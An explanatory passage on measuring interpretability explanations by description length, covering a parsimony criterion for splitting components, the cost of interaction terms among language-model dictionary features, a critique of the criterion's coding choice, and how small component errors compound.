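Suppose a component takes 1,000 bits to describe. Splitting it into ten parts of 60 bits each, with 150 bits for the connections, reduces the description to 750 bits. The split improves the explanation only if interpreting the new parts takes at most 250 bits more than interpreting the original component. Gauderis and colleagues call this rule the parsimony criterion.

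An explanation can include interactions between parts, but describing them takes extra bits. For the 16 dictionary features tested in language models, the additive formula has 17 constants, and adding a term for every pair raises this to 137. At 10 bits per constant, the description grows from 170 to 1,370 bits. Whether the pair terms are worth including depends on how accurate the explanation has to be. An aggregative property usually has a short description because one simple rule combines the parts however they are arranged. But a short description does not imply aggregativity, since the oscillator has a simple diagram and is not aggregative.

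The criterion is hard to apply because interpretation takes some people more effort than others. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models people find easier to interpret. They prove that compression then improves the explanation, but this largely follows from how they chose the code. They report no experiments on whether people find the resulting explanations easier to understand.

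Small errors in the components can also compound into a large error in the whole. If ten components in a row each make a signal 5 per cent too strong, each is within a 5 per cent tolerance, but the final signal is 63 per cent too strong.
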